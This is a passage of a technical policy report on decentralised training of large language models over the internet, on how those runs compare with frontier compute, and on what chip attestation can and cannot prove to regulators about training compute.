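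Pluralis could have put the full model together at any time, because it saved a checkpoint of every stage every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues state that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which was true of the individual volunteers but not of Pluralis. The company also ran all the nodes in the first and last stages, which had 30 per cent of the run's computing capacity, and four more in each middle stage. It recorded which nodes were present, counted their FLOP, and issued the temporary credentials that nodes needed to connect to one another, so it could exclude any contributor. A regulator would therefore have found the complete model and the list of contributors at one company.

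Pipelines do not inherently need so much central control, and Pluralis is reducing it. In September 2026, it used a 13-billion-weight model to test a version in which nodes pass activations directly to one another instead of through central trainers.

The memory of a single node also no longer limits the size of the model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes how the company Macrocosmos split a model with 100 billion weights across 16 Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three such groups, spread over five US data centres, trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped because of the cost after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, far too early to produce a useful model.

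### Keeping participants from assembling the weights

A participant who repeatedly left a pipeline and rejoined under a new name could eventually collect every stage. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a defence that makes stages copied at different times incompatible. If A is the last table of weights in one stage and B the first in the next, the two nodes choose a random invertible table T and make these changes:

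A′ = AT

B′ = T⁻¹B

A′B′ = ATT⁻¹B = AB

The product is unchanged, so the model gives the same answers. The nodes then delete T and later repeat the process with a new one.

To use single numbers in place of the tables, let A be 6 and B be 2, so their product is 12. If T is 3, A becomes 18 and B becomes 2/3, and the product is still 12. If the next T is 1/2, A becomes 9 and B becomes 4/3, which also gives 12. But someone who copied A after the first change and B after the second would get 18 × 4/3 = 24. To repair the mismatch, they would need the transforms they missed.

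Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these transforms to two existing models, with half a billion and one billion weights, and the models' perplexity changed by less than 0.01. When the billion-weight model generated text, applying a new transform every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to the response time and 10 per cent to the memory use. The transforms made training take 1.6 per cent longer, and small GPT-2 models trained with them finished within 0.01 of the usual loss. The training tests used an optimiser called Muon, which works well with the transforms, whereas Pluralis-8B used AdamW.

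Long and colleagues also tried to repair a billion-weight model made of mismatched layers. At first it performed about as badly as a model with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the compute needed to train it from scratch. An attacker who saw the same text go through at both times could work out the missing transform directly, but the team considers that easy to prevent. All the experiments ran on single machines, so the defence has not yet been tested against real attackers.

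The transforms would hinder inspectors as well as thieves. To reassemble the model, an inspector would have to copy every stage between one transform and the next, because copies made before and after a transform would not fit together. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents safety evaluations of the weights and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown.

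### Splitting by expert or by block

Some models are easier to divide because they do not use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several alternative sub-networks, or experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Learning@home, a 2020 system by Ryabinin and Gusev, placed the experts on volunteers' computers. But it supported only certain model designs, and Ryabinin and colleagues put its minimum bandwidth at one gigabit per second.

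*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPES, a method in which each node trains its own experts for many steps before synchronising with the others. All nodes also train the parts that the experts share, and average them as in DiLoCo. Each node keeps the other nodes' experts frozen, so it stores only their weights, not their gradients or AdamW's extra numbers. For a model with 2 billion weights on 16 separate 48-gigabyte chips, SPES reduced the memory per node from 55 gigabytes to 35 and the traffic by a third.

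Each expert learns only from the text its own node processes, so SPES blends similar experts early in training to share what they have learned. The models with 2, 7 and 9 billion weights all performed about as well as centrally trained models with similar compute, though the largest started from an existing model. But SPES divides only the training. Every node still stores the complete model, so an inspector who examined a single node would find all the weights.

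In a normal pipeline, a stage cannot learn until later stages send back gradients. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) removes this dependence by giving each block of layers its own task. The block receives the preceding text and the correct answer with random noise added, and learns to recover the answer. One block learns to handle heavy noise and another light noise. To generate text, the finished model starts from pure noise and applies the blocks in order.

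The best BlockTrain model had three blocks of four layers, or about 40 million weights in all. It predicted Wikipedia text byte by byte with a loss of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for a conventional model. In a simulated network, training went almost as well when 86 per cent of the updates arrived on time as when all of them did, but considerably worse when 22 per cent did. A real test on three internet-connected machines got the loss down only to 1.811. Toth and Oprisa also report running a 75.8-billion-weight model across three machines, but only to generate output, so they have not yet shown that BlockTrain can train a large model.

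### When most devices only generate text

After the initial training on text, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Only the last step changes the weights. Most of the computing goes into generating the answers, which different machines can do independently.

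*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this division of labour to train a model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers' machines downloaded the current weights, wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems, and sent them to a central group of trusted machines, which updated the weights and distributed new versions through relay servers. The volunteers' machines kept working with slightly outdated weights during the transfer, so they didn't have to wait for it to finish. Generating answers took about 4.5 times as much compute as updating the weights, so only 18 per cent of the run's operations had to take place on the trusted machines.

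Since Prime Intellect could not trust the volunteers, it required them to send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results for every 32 tokens. A validator with the same weights could check the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the volunteer had produced the text. This check showed that the right model had written an answer, but an inspector without the weights could not have repeated it.

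In this kind of training, unlike in a pipeline, the node holds the whole model. But it performs the same computation as a machine that answers customers' questions, so an accurate record of its activity would not show that its answers were later used to train the model.

### What each party can see

In most of these methods, a participant can read the text it works on, even in the middle of a Pluralis pipeline. A node there needs the identity of each token to add back the fixed part t, so the compression formula implies that it receives those identities along with the activations.

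The software on a node may know more about the total compute than its chip's own operations reveal. In Pluralis-8B, the nodes shared a count of steps and used it to decide when to update their weights. Each step covered 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens, and the run had about 60,000 steps:

60,000 × 2,048 × 4,096 ≈ 5.0 × 10^11 tokens.

This and the model's published size are enough to estimate the whole run's compute from information on any one node. An attestation that covered the training software and its shared counter could therefore reveal more than one chip's operation count. That depends on how the software works, because an organiser could instead keep the count centrally and send each node only its next task.

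| Method | One chip | One node | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo and SparseLoCo | Part of a replica, or all of a small one; its current text | A full replica; its own portion of the text | The full model; the text it assigned |
| Pipeline, as in Pluralis-8B | One stage; the passages sent to it | The same, with one chip per node | The full model, from its checkpoints; all the text |
| Pipeline with changing transforms | One stage, which fits only stages from the same period | The same, with one chip per node | The full model only if it can copy every stage between two transforms |
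| SPES, with one chip per node | The full model, of which it trains only some experts; its own text | The same | The full model |
| BlockTrain | One block and the shared token table; its own text | The same, with one chip per node | The full model, assembled from the blocks |
| Reinforcement learning, as in INTELLECT-2 | All or part of the current model; the problems and answers it works on | The full current model; its own problems and answers | The full model; all the answers sent in, with their scores |
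| Total compute, in all methods | Only its own operations | Its own operations and any shared counters | A good estimate for accepted work, less certain for failed or late work |

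## How large training on scattered hardware has become

The largest training run that separate parties have completed over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much. However, companies that connect their own sites by fibre already train some frontier models in several buildings at once.

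### Runs over the internet since 2024

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 came first, at the end of 2024. The start-up Nous Research followed in 2025 with Consilience 40B, trained by approved participants on its Psyche network. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called it the largest distributed pretraining run up to then, by both number of weights and amount of data. (Pretraining is a model's initial training on large amounts of text.) Covenant-72B, Orion-100B, Pluralis-8B and Teutonic-I came in 2026. Teutonic-I's participants trained it in relay instead of jointly.

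The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The FLOP figures come from the 6ND formula, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues report.

| Date | Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Links | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved nodes | Internet | 32.7 |
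| 2025 | Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | Internet | 24.2 |
| Sept 2025 (start) | Node0 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 consumer graphics cards | Internet | – |
| March 2026 | Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, up to 20 per round | Internet | 67.1 |
| Mid-2026 | Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 rented chips in five data centres | Internet, about 1 gigabit/s | – |
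| July 2026 | Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 volunteer nodes, about 60 at a time | Internet, 200 megabits/s | – |
| Aug 2026 | Teutonic-I | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Open contest, 203 accepted entries | None needed during training | 75.3 |

More compute did not reliably produce a better model. Consilience used almost five times as much as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Nous Research described the run as proof that the method worked, then turned to training several new models in parallel, with more attention to quality. Orion-100B has the most weights of any model in the table but used the least compute.

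Teutonic-I is hard to place on this scale because people could train it by any method on any hardware. From June to August 2026, anyone could take the best version so far, train it further, and submit the result. A program tested both versions on the same passages and accepted the new one only if it was statistically almost certain to predict text better by a set margin. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded. The model card, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, gives an average of 62.3 per cent over 11 benchmarks, against 57.6 for Covenant-72B, but it does not name the training data sets or report whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions.

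The relay is difficult for an inspector because the participants' machines didn't need to exchange anything while they trained, so each contribution could be an ordinary local job. The finished model's total compute is the sum of many such jobs, and the card doesn't report it.

### Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own token, TAO. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join without approval. Renting that many costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz, who objects that almost no one can join on such terms. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. On average, 24.4 were active at a time, and the run used the work of 16.9 of them.

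Paying strangers for training invites them to fake it. Covenant AI used a scoring system called Gauntlet, in which a validator program did the following in each round:

1. It ran quick checks on every participant, for example whether their copy of the model matched the shared one.
2. For a sample of participants, it measured the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying their pseudo-gradient. A useful contribution lowers the error.
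3. It compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Someone who had really trained on the assigned text should do better there. A larger gain on the other text suggested copying and earned a negative score.
4. It combined these results with a running ranking of past performance and selected up to 20 contributions.

The system also rescaled each contribution towards the median size so that no single participant could dominate the average. Gauntlet's scores measured how useful a contribution was, not how much computing had gone into it, so they cannot replace a record of FLOP.

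A round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time, well above INTELLECT-1's figure. Lidin and colleagues report these times for download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second, but fetching about 40 gigabytes of messages in 70 seconds would require some 4.5 gigabits per second. Either the connections were faster or part of the transfer overlapped with training.

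Recruitment was a harder problem than communication. Participation was lower than the schedule had assumed, so the organisers had to hold the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps to give the run time to reach its token target. *Checkpoint one*, an early progress report from templarresearch, already described the team's plan to reduce the computing power that each participant needed.

Covenant-72B's most noticed result was its MMLU score of 67.1, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It used a little over half the compute (LLaMA-2-70B took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula), but did worse on several tests of everyday reasoning, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 against 84.3. A closer match is K2, a model with 65 billion weights that its developers trained in an ordinary cluster on 1.4 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and lost on four, mostly by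 small margins, so training over the internet evidently did not badly harm its performance.

The comparison with LLaMA-2 is a weak guide to the distance from the frontier. Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023 and has since trained Llama 3 and Llama 4. Teutonic-I later beat both LLaMA-2-70B and Covenant-72B on MMLU with about an eighth as many weights. Even after further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B solved only 26.3 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions for school students.

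### Companies that join their own sites

Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres. According to *multicluster training*, a collection of technical notes, each group of 4,096 chips held one replica of the model, and the replicas trained in step within and across sites. Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings in a similar way.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used 16,000 chips in one building for Llama 3 and more than 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. Traffic between buildings made up 11.3 per cent of the total, and 99 per cent of that traffic arrived within 85 microseconds. A signal in fibre takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the buildings were almost certainly no more than 17 kilometres apart. On a satellite image they would look like one campus or a group of neighbouring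 sites.

Training is likely to spread further with the next generation of models. Li and colleagues write that Meta's future models will need millions of chips, more than one location can power, and that some regions may be over 200 kilometres apart. Their test equipment includes reels of fibre up to 500 kilometres long. For now, Meta considers only methods that don't change the training result. This excludes DiLoCo and similar methods, so the links must carry full gradients at every step.

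The best way to divide training between buildings depends on the model. With an ordinary model, Meta does best by placing different replicas in different buildings. A mixture-of-experts model has far more weights for the same amount of computing, so its gradients are far larger. As the number of experts grows, it becomes more efficient to put successive pipeline stages in different buildings and send activations between them, in which case no building does the computing for the whole model.

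Epoch AI modelled a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre in the eastern United States. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days would allow 4.8 seconds per update. Sending the gradients of 72 trillion weights at six petabits per second would take about 0.2 seconds, and the distance would add 24 milliseconds. The exchange would therefore slow training by at most 5 per cent. The network would add less than 1 per cent to the construction cost.

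Epoch AI's plan needs six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Microsoft's network for joining its AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what the plan needs. The plan therefore requires dedicated cables that nobody has laid yet, but no new science. One company would own the chips, operate the links and keep the records.

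### How fast the gap is closing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing fivefold. If both trends continued, the internet runs would gain a factor of four on the frontier every year. A gap of 1,000 would close in

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0 years.

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of a factor of about 2,000. This is consistent with the ratio of about 1,700 between Grok 4 and Consilience, the largest training run completed over the internet by then.

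The frontier has probably moved well beyond Grok 4 since then. Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could perform about 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at half its peak speed. No run of that size is known, but fivefold yearly growth since Grok 4 would give a similar figure. Such a run would use about 12,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

Growth in the size of internet training runs has slowed. Covenant-72B was eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 and came 15 months later, a growth rate of about fivefold a year. None of the later runs in the table with a known total comes near it. If Covenant-72B is still the largest in December 2026, growth will have averaged less than threefold a year over two years. These rates are based on only a handful of runs, and one well-funded project could change the trend. But the 20-fold rate began with tiny experiments, which are easy to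 scale up. The next table shows how many years internet runs would need to catch up with the frontier if the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Yearly growth of internet runs | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.0 years | 6.8 years |
| 10-fold | 10.0 years | 13.6 years |
| Fivefold or less | Never | Never |

Training on scattered hardware would reach a fixed regulatory threshold sooner than it would catch up with the frontier, which keeps advancing. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Compute would grow that much in about one year at 20-fold annual growth, or in just under two years at fivefold.

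### Whether the hardware could be gathered

Covenant-72B fell short of the frontier mainly because it had few chips. At full strength, its 20 participants processed

20 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 236 million tokens

per round of about 21 minutes. (The factors are participants, steps, passages per step and tokens per passage.) By the 6ND formula, that is a speed of about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^14 for each of 160 chips.

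The open model Marin is a useful comparison for Covenant AI's run. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token and was to train for about three months. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, puts the run at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 racks of 72 chips. Over three months, each chip would average about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The comparison is rough because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently and some of Covenant AI's participants had more than eight chips. Still, Marin's advantage seems to come from having five times as many chips rather than using them more efficiently.

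Epoch AI gives a much higher speed for Covenant AI's network, 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate the run would have taken six days, but 110,000 steps at the reported pace take almost eight weeks. The higher figure is probably the chips' peak speed. Epoch AI puts a frontier data centre at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, fast enough to repeat the Covenant-72B run in under half an hour.

Three comparisons suggest how large a pool might become. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate the movements of proteins on their own computers. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 30 times Covenant-72B's speed. At that rate, a pool would perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training run. This estimate assumes that the volunteers sustain their peak throughout and that communication doesn't slow the training. If training lost as much speed as Pluralis-8B did, the total would be about 1.3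 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU's threshold.

Unlike training, however, protein simulations divide into independent tasks that suit almost any computer. A run like Pluralis-8B would need nearly 20,000 volunteers connected at once, instead of about 60, to reach 10^25 FLOP in 40 days, and Pluralis would have to enlarge its own share of the hardware in proportion. Node0 attracted well over a thousand people or machines, which is still far short of 20,000 at once.

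Bitcoin gives an idea of how much hardware people might contribute to training if they were paid. Epoch AI values the network's machines and buildings at $30 billion, about the price of a gigawatt AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison is only of money, since Bitcoin miners use chips that perform a single kind of calculation and cannot train models. It also assumes that investors would expect similar returns from training, but a trained model that anyone can download is difficult to sell.

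The existing stock of AI chips is the most worrying comparison for a regulator. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in December 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2 per cent of them. Since 2,600 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, one chip in 6,000 would have been enough for a run of that size, or slightly more to allow for slower links. Nobody knows how many chips sit idle for months at a time, though their owners can usually rent them to ordinary customers.

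Markets for spare computing capacity already exist. One of them, Gensyn, reported the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s on its opening day in April 2026, according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz. If all of these chips were used to train one model for 90 days at half their peak speed, they would perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. But many customers share such a market, so a single customer may not be able to use all of its advertised capacity.

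Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their fast growth could last three to six years. Those durations fit only if the available hardware grows about fivefold a year. If the hardware pool stayed fixed, 20-fold annual growth would reach a factor of 50 in 16 months and a factor of 5,000 in less than three years. Internet runs would then run out of hardware before they caught up with the frontier, but growth by most factors in that range would still take them above 10^25 FLOP.

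### Whether start-ups are returning to central clusters

After training INTELLECT-1 and running INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning on scattered hardware, Prime Intellect returned to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger run that improved an existing model. Epoch AI still considers INTELLECT-3 a step towards larger scattered runs because it used the same kind of reinforcement learning as INTELLECT-2, in which most machines only generate text.

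Not all of the other start-ups have followed. Pluralis continues to work with volunteers, Nous Research announced its new models for the Psyche network, and Macrocosmos plans to open later versions of Orion to consumer hardware. Macrocosmos rented all 48 chips for Orion-100B from data centres, so its largest run was scattered but did not yet rely on volunteers.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after announcing its model. According to BlockEden.xyz, Covenant AI's founder accused Bittensor's leadership of controlling a supposedly decentralised network and sold about $10 million worth of its token, TAO, and the token's price fell by at least a fifth. Participants restarted the training network from its public code without the company. A regulator that had dealt only with Covenant AI would have lost its contact even though the network was still running.

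The restarted network announced a run for May 2026 to train a model with a trillion weights. On 2 June it instead began the contest that produced Teutonic-I, which has less than a hundredth as many. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model card for Teutonic-I's successor, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 110 billion weights, all still random.

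## What a chip can attest to

Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet runs, used Nvidia's B200 chips. In a suitable server, each chip can produce a signed report about itself. Nvidia designed these reports for cloud customers, who want proof that a rented machine is genuine and that its owner cannot read their data. A regulator would want to know how much training a chip has done and for which model, but the existing reports contain neither.

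### How a chip proves its state

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines common terms for this kind of check. The device is the attester, and the information it provides about itself is evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and passes the result to a relying party, which acts on it. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce reliable evidence. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. A measurement here is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file or program that changes if the contents change even slightly.

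If a regulator used the system, the chip would be the attester and the regulator the relying party. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the process for the generations that include the B200 and the H100. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the chip. A certificate vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
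2. At start-up, a fixed part of the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, and loads only firmware that passes.
3. The chip's driver opens an encrypted session with the chip. The driver runs on the server's main processor, inside a confidential virtual machine, a protected area whose memory the server's owner cannot read or alter.
4. The verifier's side supplies a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use.
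5. The chip signs a report containing the nonce and its measurements. An old report would have the wrong nonce, so nobody can pass it off as new.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values. In protected mode, the chip runs ordinary programs only after these checks succeed.

The main processor must also support a protected mode, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and it produces its own signed report on the virtual machine. Intel describes using two verification services, its own and Nvidia's, with Nvidia's checking the AI chip.

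One confidential virtual machine can use up to eight AI chips, so the single-chip limit on protected mode described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* no longer applies. Traffic between the eight chips is unencrypted on the H100 generation but encrypted on the B200 generation. Participants in Covenant-72B needed at least eight chips each, so one virtual machine could have covered a whole node of that size, but not the whole training run.

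### What Nvidia's report leaves out

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items in the current version of the attestation result for each chip. Most concern certificates, signatures and whether the measurements matched. The others include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging is switched on. An optional item identifies the chip's links to the switches that connect it to neighbouring chips.

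A valid attestation result establishes that the chip is genuine and runs known firmware. Together with the processor's report, it can also show that the work is running in protected mode. The result doesn't include total FLOPs, hours of use, a description of the work or a list of chips at other sites. A chip used to train one replica of a frontier model could return the same result as one used to answer customers' questions.

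The processor's report includes a hash of the software in the virtual machine at start-up. The regulator could recognize a published training program by its known hash. But if the developer used its own training code, the hash would match nothing on the regulator's list, and the regulator couldn't tell from it what the software did.

Protected mode can even make an inspection harder, because it keeps a customer's model secret from the machine's owner. An owner who wanted to help an inspector could pass on the signed reports, but could not show what was in the protected memory. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), most enterprise hardware providers in decentralised computing networks use processors that support TDX, often with Nvidia's recent chips.

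### Tying a report to a dataset or a model

Property attestation adds information about the computation. Software inside the protected machine performs an operation, hashes its inputs and outputs, and includes the hashes in the signed report. The report can then show, for example, that a certain model resulted from a certain dataset and training program.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) extended the idea to large language models. It covers dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning, testing and answering questions. For training, the report includes the AI chip's own attestation and hashes of the model's design, the training settings, the dataset, the program that splits text into tokens, and the finished model.

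A regulator could use these hashes to help estimate a run's training compute, though they don't record FLOP directly. The developer would hand over the design, settings and dataset, and the regulator would check that they matched the signed hashes. The regulator could then calculate the training compute from the number of weights and tokens, using the 6ND formula. This would be stronger evidence than the developer's unsupported estimate, but it would cover only the runs that the developer chose to attest.

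Training datasets are often too large for protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the owner could change a record after the software had checked it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Since training usually reads records in random order, the combined hash must not depend on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the individual hashes:

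H = h(d_1, 1) × h(d_2, 2) × … × h(d_n, n) mod q

Here d_i is the i-th record, h turns the record and its position number into a large number called a hash, and "mod q" means taking the remainder after dividing by q, a 2,048-bit prime. To use small numbers as an example, if the three hashes are 5, 7 and 11 and q is 13, the product is 385 and the remainder is 8, whatever order the hashes are multiplied in. Replacing the second record with one whose hash is 6 would change the product to 330 and the remainder to 5. Including the position numbers makes it possible to detect when one record is supplied in place of another.

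The prototype used an Intel server and a single H100. The next table compares running times in protected mode with and without PAL\*M. In the first four rows, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
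| Preparing a hundredth of the BookCorpus text collection | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Answering one question with Llama-3.1-8B | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |
| Answering 50 questions in one session | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |

(The percentages that Chantasantitam and colleagues report are lower because they divide the extra time by a total that includes it.) Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the operation. This adds little to training GPT-2, which takes about 43 milliseconds per record, but proportionally much more to preparing a record, which takes only about four. When the whole dataset fitted into protected memory, PAL\*M hashed it once and added about three seconds to nearly seven hours of training. When the model answers questions, most of the extra time probably goes into hashing its 15 gigabytes of weights, which would explain why the measurements took about as long for one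 question as for 50.

The overhead looks acceptable for training, but the test was tiny. Even at peak speed throughout the test, one H100 could have performed only about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each node in a larger run could prove which part of the dataset it used. They leave proofs of distributed training to future work, partly because some nodes might be corrupt.

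Property attestation would suit some ways of dividing a training run better than others. A round of DiLoCo on one node is much like the fine-tuning that PAL\*M already covers. A node in the middle of a pipeline works on its neighbours' results, so its attestation would have to depend on theirs.

PAL\*M also relies on the software behaving correctly after start-up. An attacker who exploited a flaw in a machine-learning library could swap the weights after the software had hashed them, and the report would still look valid. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in November with a system called EVOLVE. It routes a program's relevant memory writes through a small monitor, which marks the signed report as failed if anything but the requested operation changes the output.

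EVOLVE made requests take 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. All the models ran on the main processor, and the largest took up 29 megabytes. The monitor cannot detect writes on an AI chip, where nearly all the work of training a large model happens, so extending it to such training is future work.

### What a chip would need to record its own work

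*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. It rates attestation that builds on today's commercial products as near-term. It places on-chip compute measurement and detailed workload attestation in the research category, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

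The most important missing part is a trustworthy counter. The H100 has performance counters for FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Full protected mode disables them because detailed readings could reveal what a customer is computing, so a regulator cannot currently get both a report from that mode and a counter reading for the same work. Nvidia could probably avoid this conflict by designing and protecting an occasional total, which would reveal much less than detailed live readings.

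The survey compares three designs for a counter:

- Adapting the existing counters would be cheapest, but offers the weakest protection against an owner who wants to falsify them.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
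- Thousands of small security blocks could be part of the AI chip itself, each tracking an allowance of authorised computation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The survey doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A regulator would wait five and a half to eight years from the start of the work.

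The chip would also need secure storage for its totals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a log with 16 bytes to identify each session of a chip's use and 12 for its FLOP. Twelve bytes can hold a number up to about 8 × 10^28, far more than one chip could reach. A million entries would take about 28 megabytes, so space is no obstacle. But the proposed log starts when the chip is switched on, and a lifetime total would have to survive restarts in memory that the owner cannot erase. Today's protected mode instead destroys its session keys at every reset. (Saving snapshots of the model's weights, for a different kind of check, would take much more space.)

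A trusted clock would show when the work took place. Birkholz and colleagues note that many protected environments have no clock of their own, but regular challenges could provide much of the same information. Suppose a chip reports a count of 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP in reply to one nonce and 5.8 × 10^21 in reply to another 90 days later. If the counter can only go up, the chip must have performed 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP in between. The verifier would not learn which days the chip was busy, but it would not need to know that to enforce a limit on total compute.

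Even a perfect counter would count training together with other work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for customers when all of it is training one model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a signed receipt to every intermediate result, such as a gradient or a set of weights, to record how much computation went into it. No product yet issues these receipts, which would tie the count to a particular model as well as to a chip.

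The last requirement is a reporting channel. The internet connection and the verification services exist, but the chip produces a report only when software requests one.

| Feature | In current products | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A secret key and a unique identifier | Nothing on the chip itself |
| Software record | Hashes of the firmware, driver and protected virtual machine | Reference values for training programs |
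| FLOP counter | Performance counters, disabled in full protected mode | A total that the owner cannot falsify |
| Storage | Session keys, which the chip destroys at reset | A log that survives restarts |
| Clock | A nonce from the verifier | A trusted clock, or regular challenges |
| Reporting | A signed answer on request | Regular reports, and a penalty for missing ones |

### Whom the regulator must trust, and who need not answer

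Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their keys, publishes the reference values and runs a verification service. It also documents a local verifier, so a regulator could run the check itself, but the check would still depend on Nvidia's certificates and reference values. If Nvidia certified a false key, by mistake or under pressure from a government, the regulator's check would accept it. A country that distrusted the United States might not find such evidence convincing.

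Physical attacks have defeated some protected modes, and Nvidia does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection need not be absolute, as long as tampering costs companies more than compliance and tampering by states leaves traces that inspectors can find.

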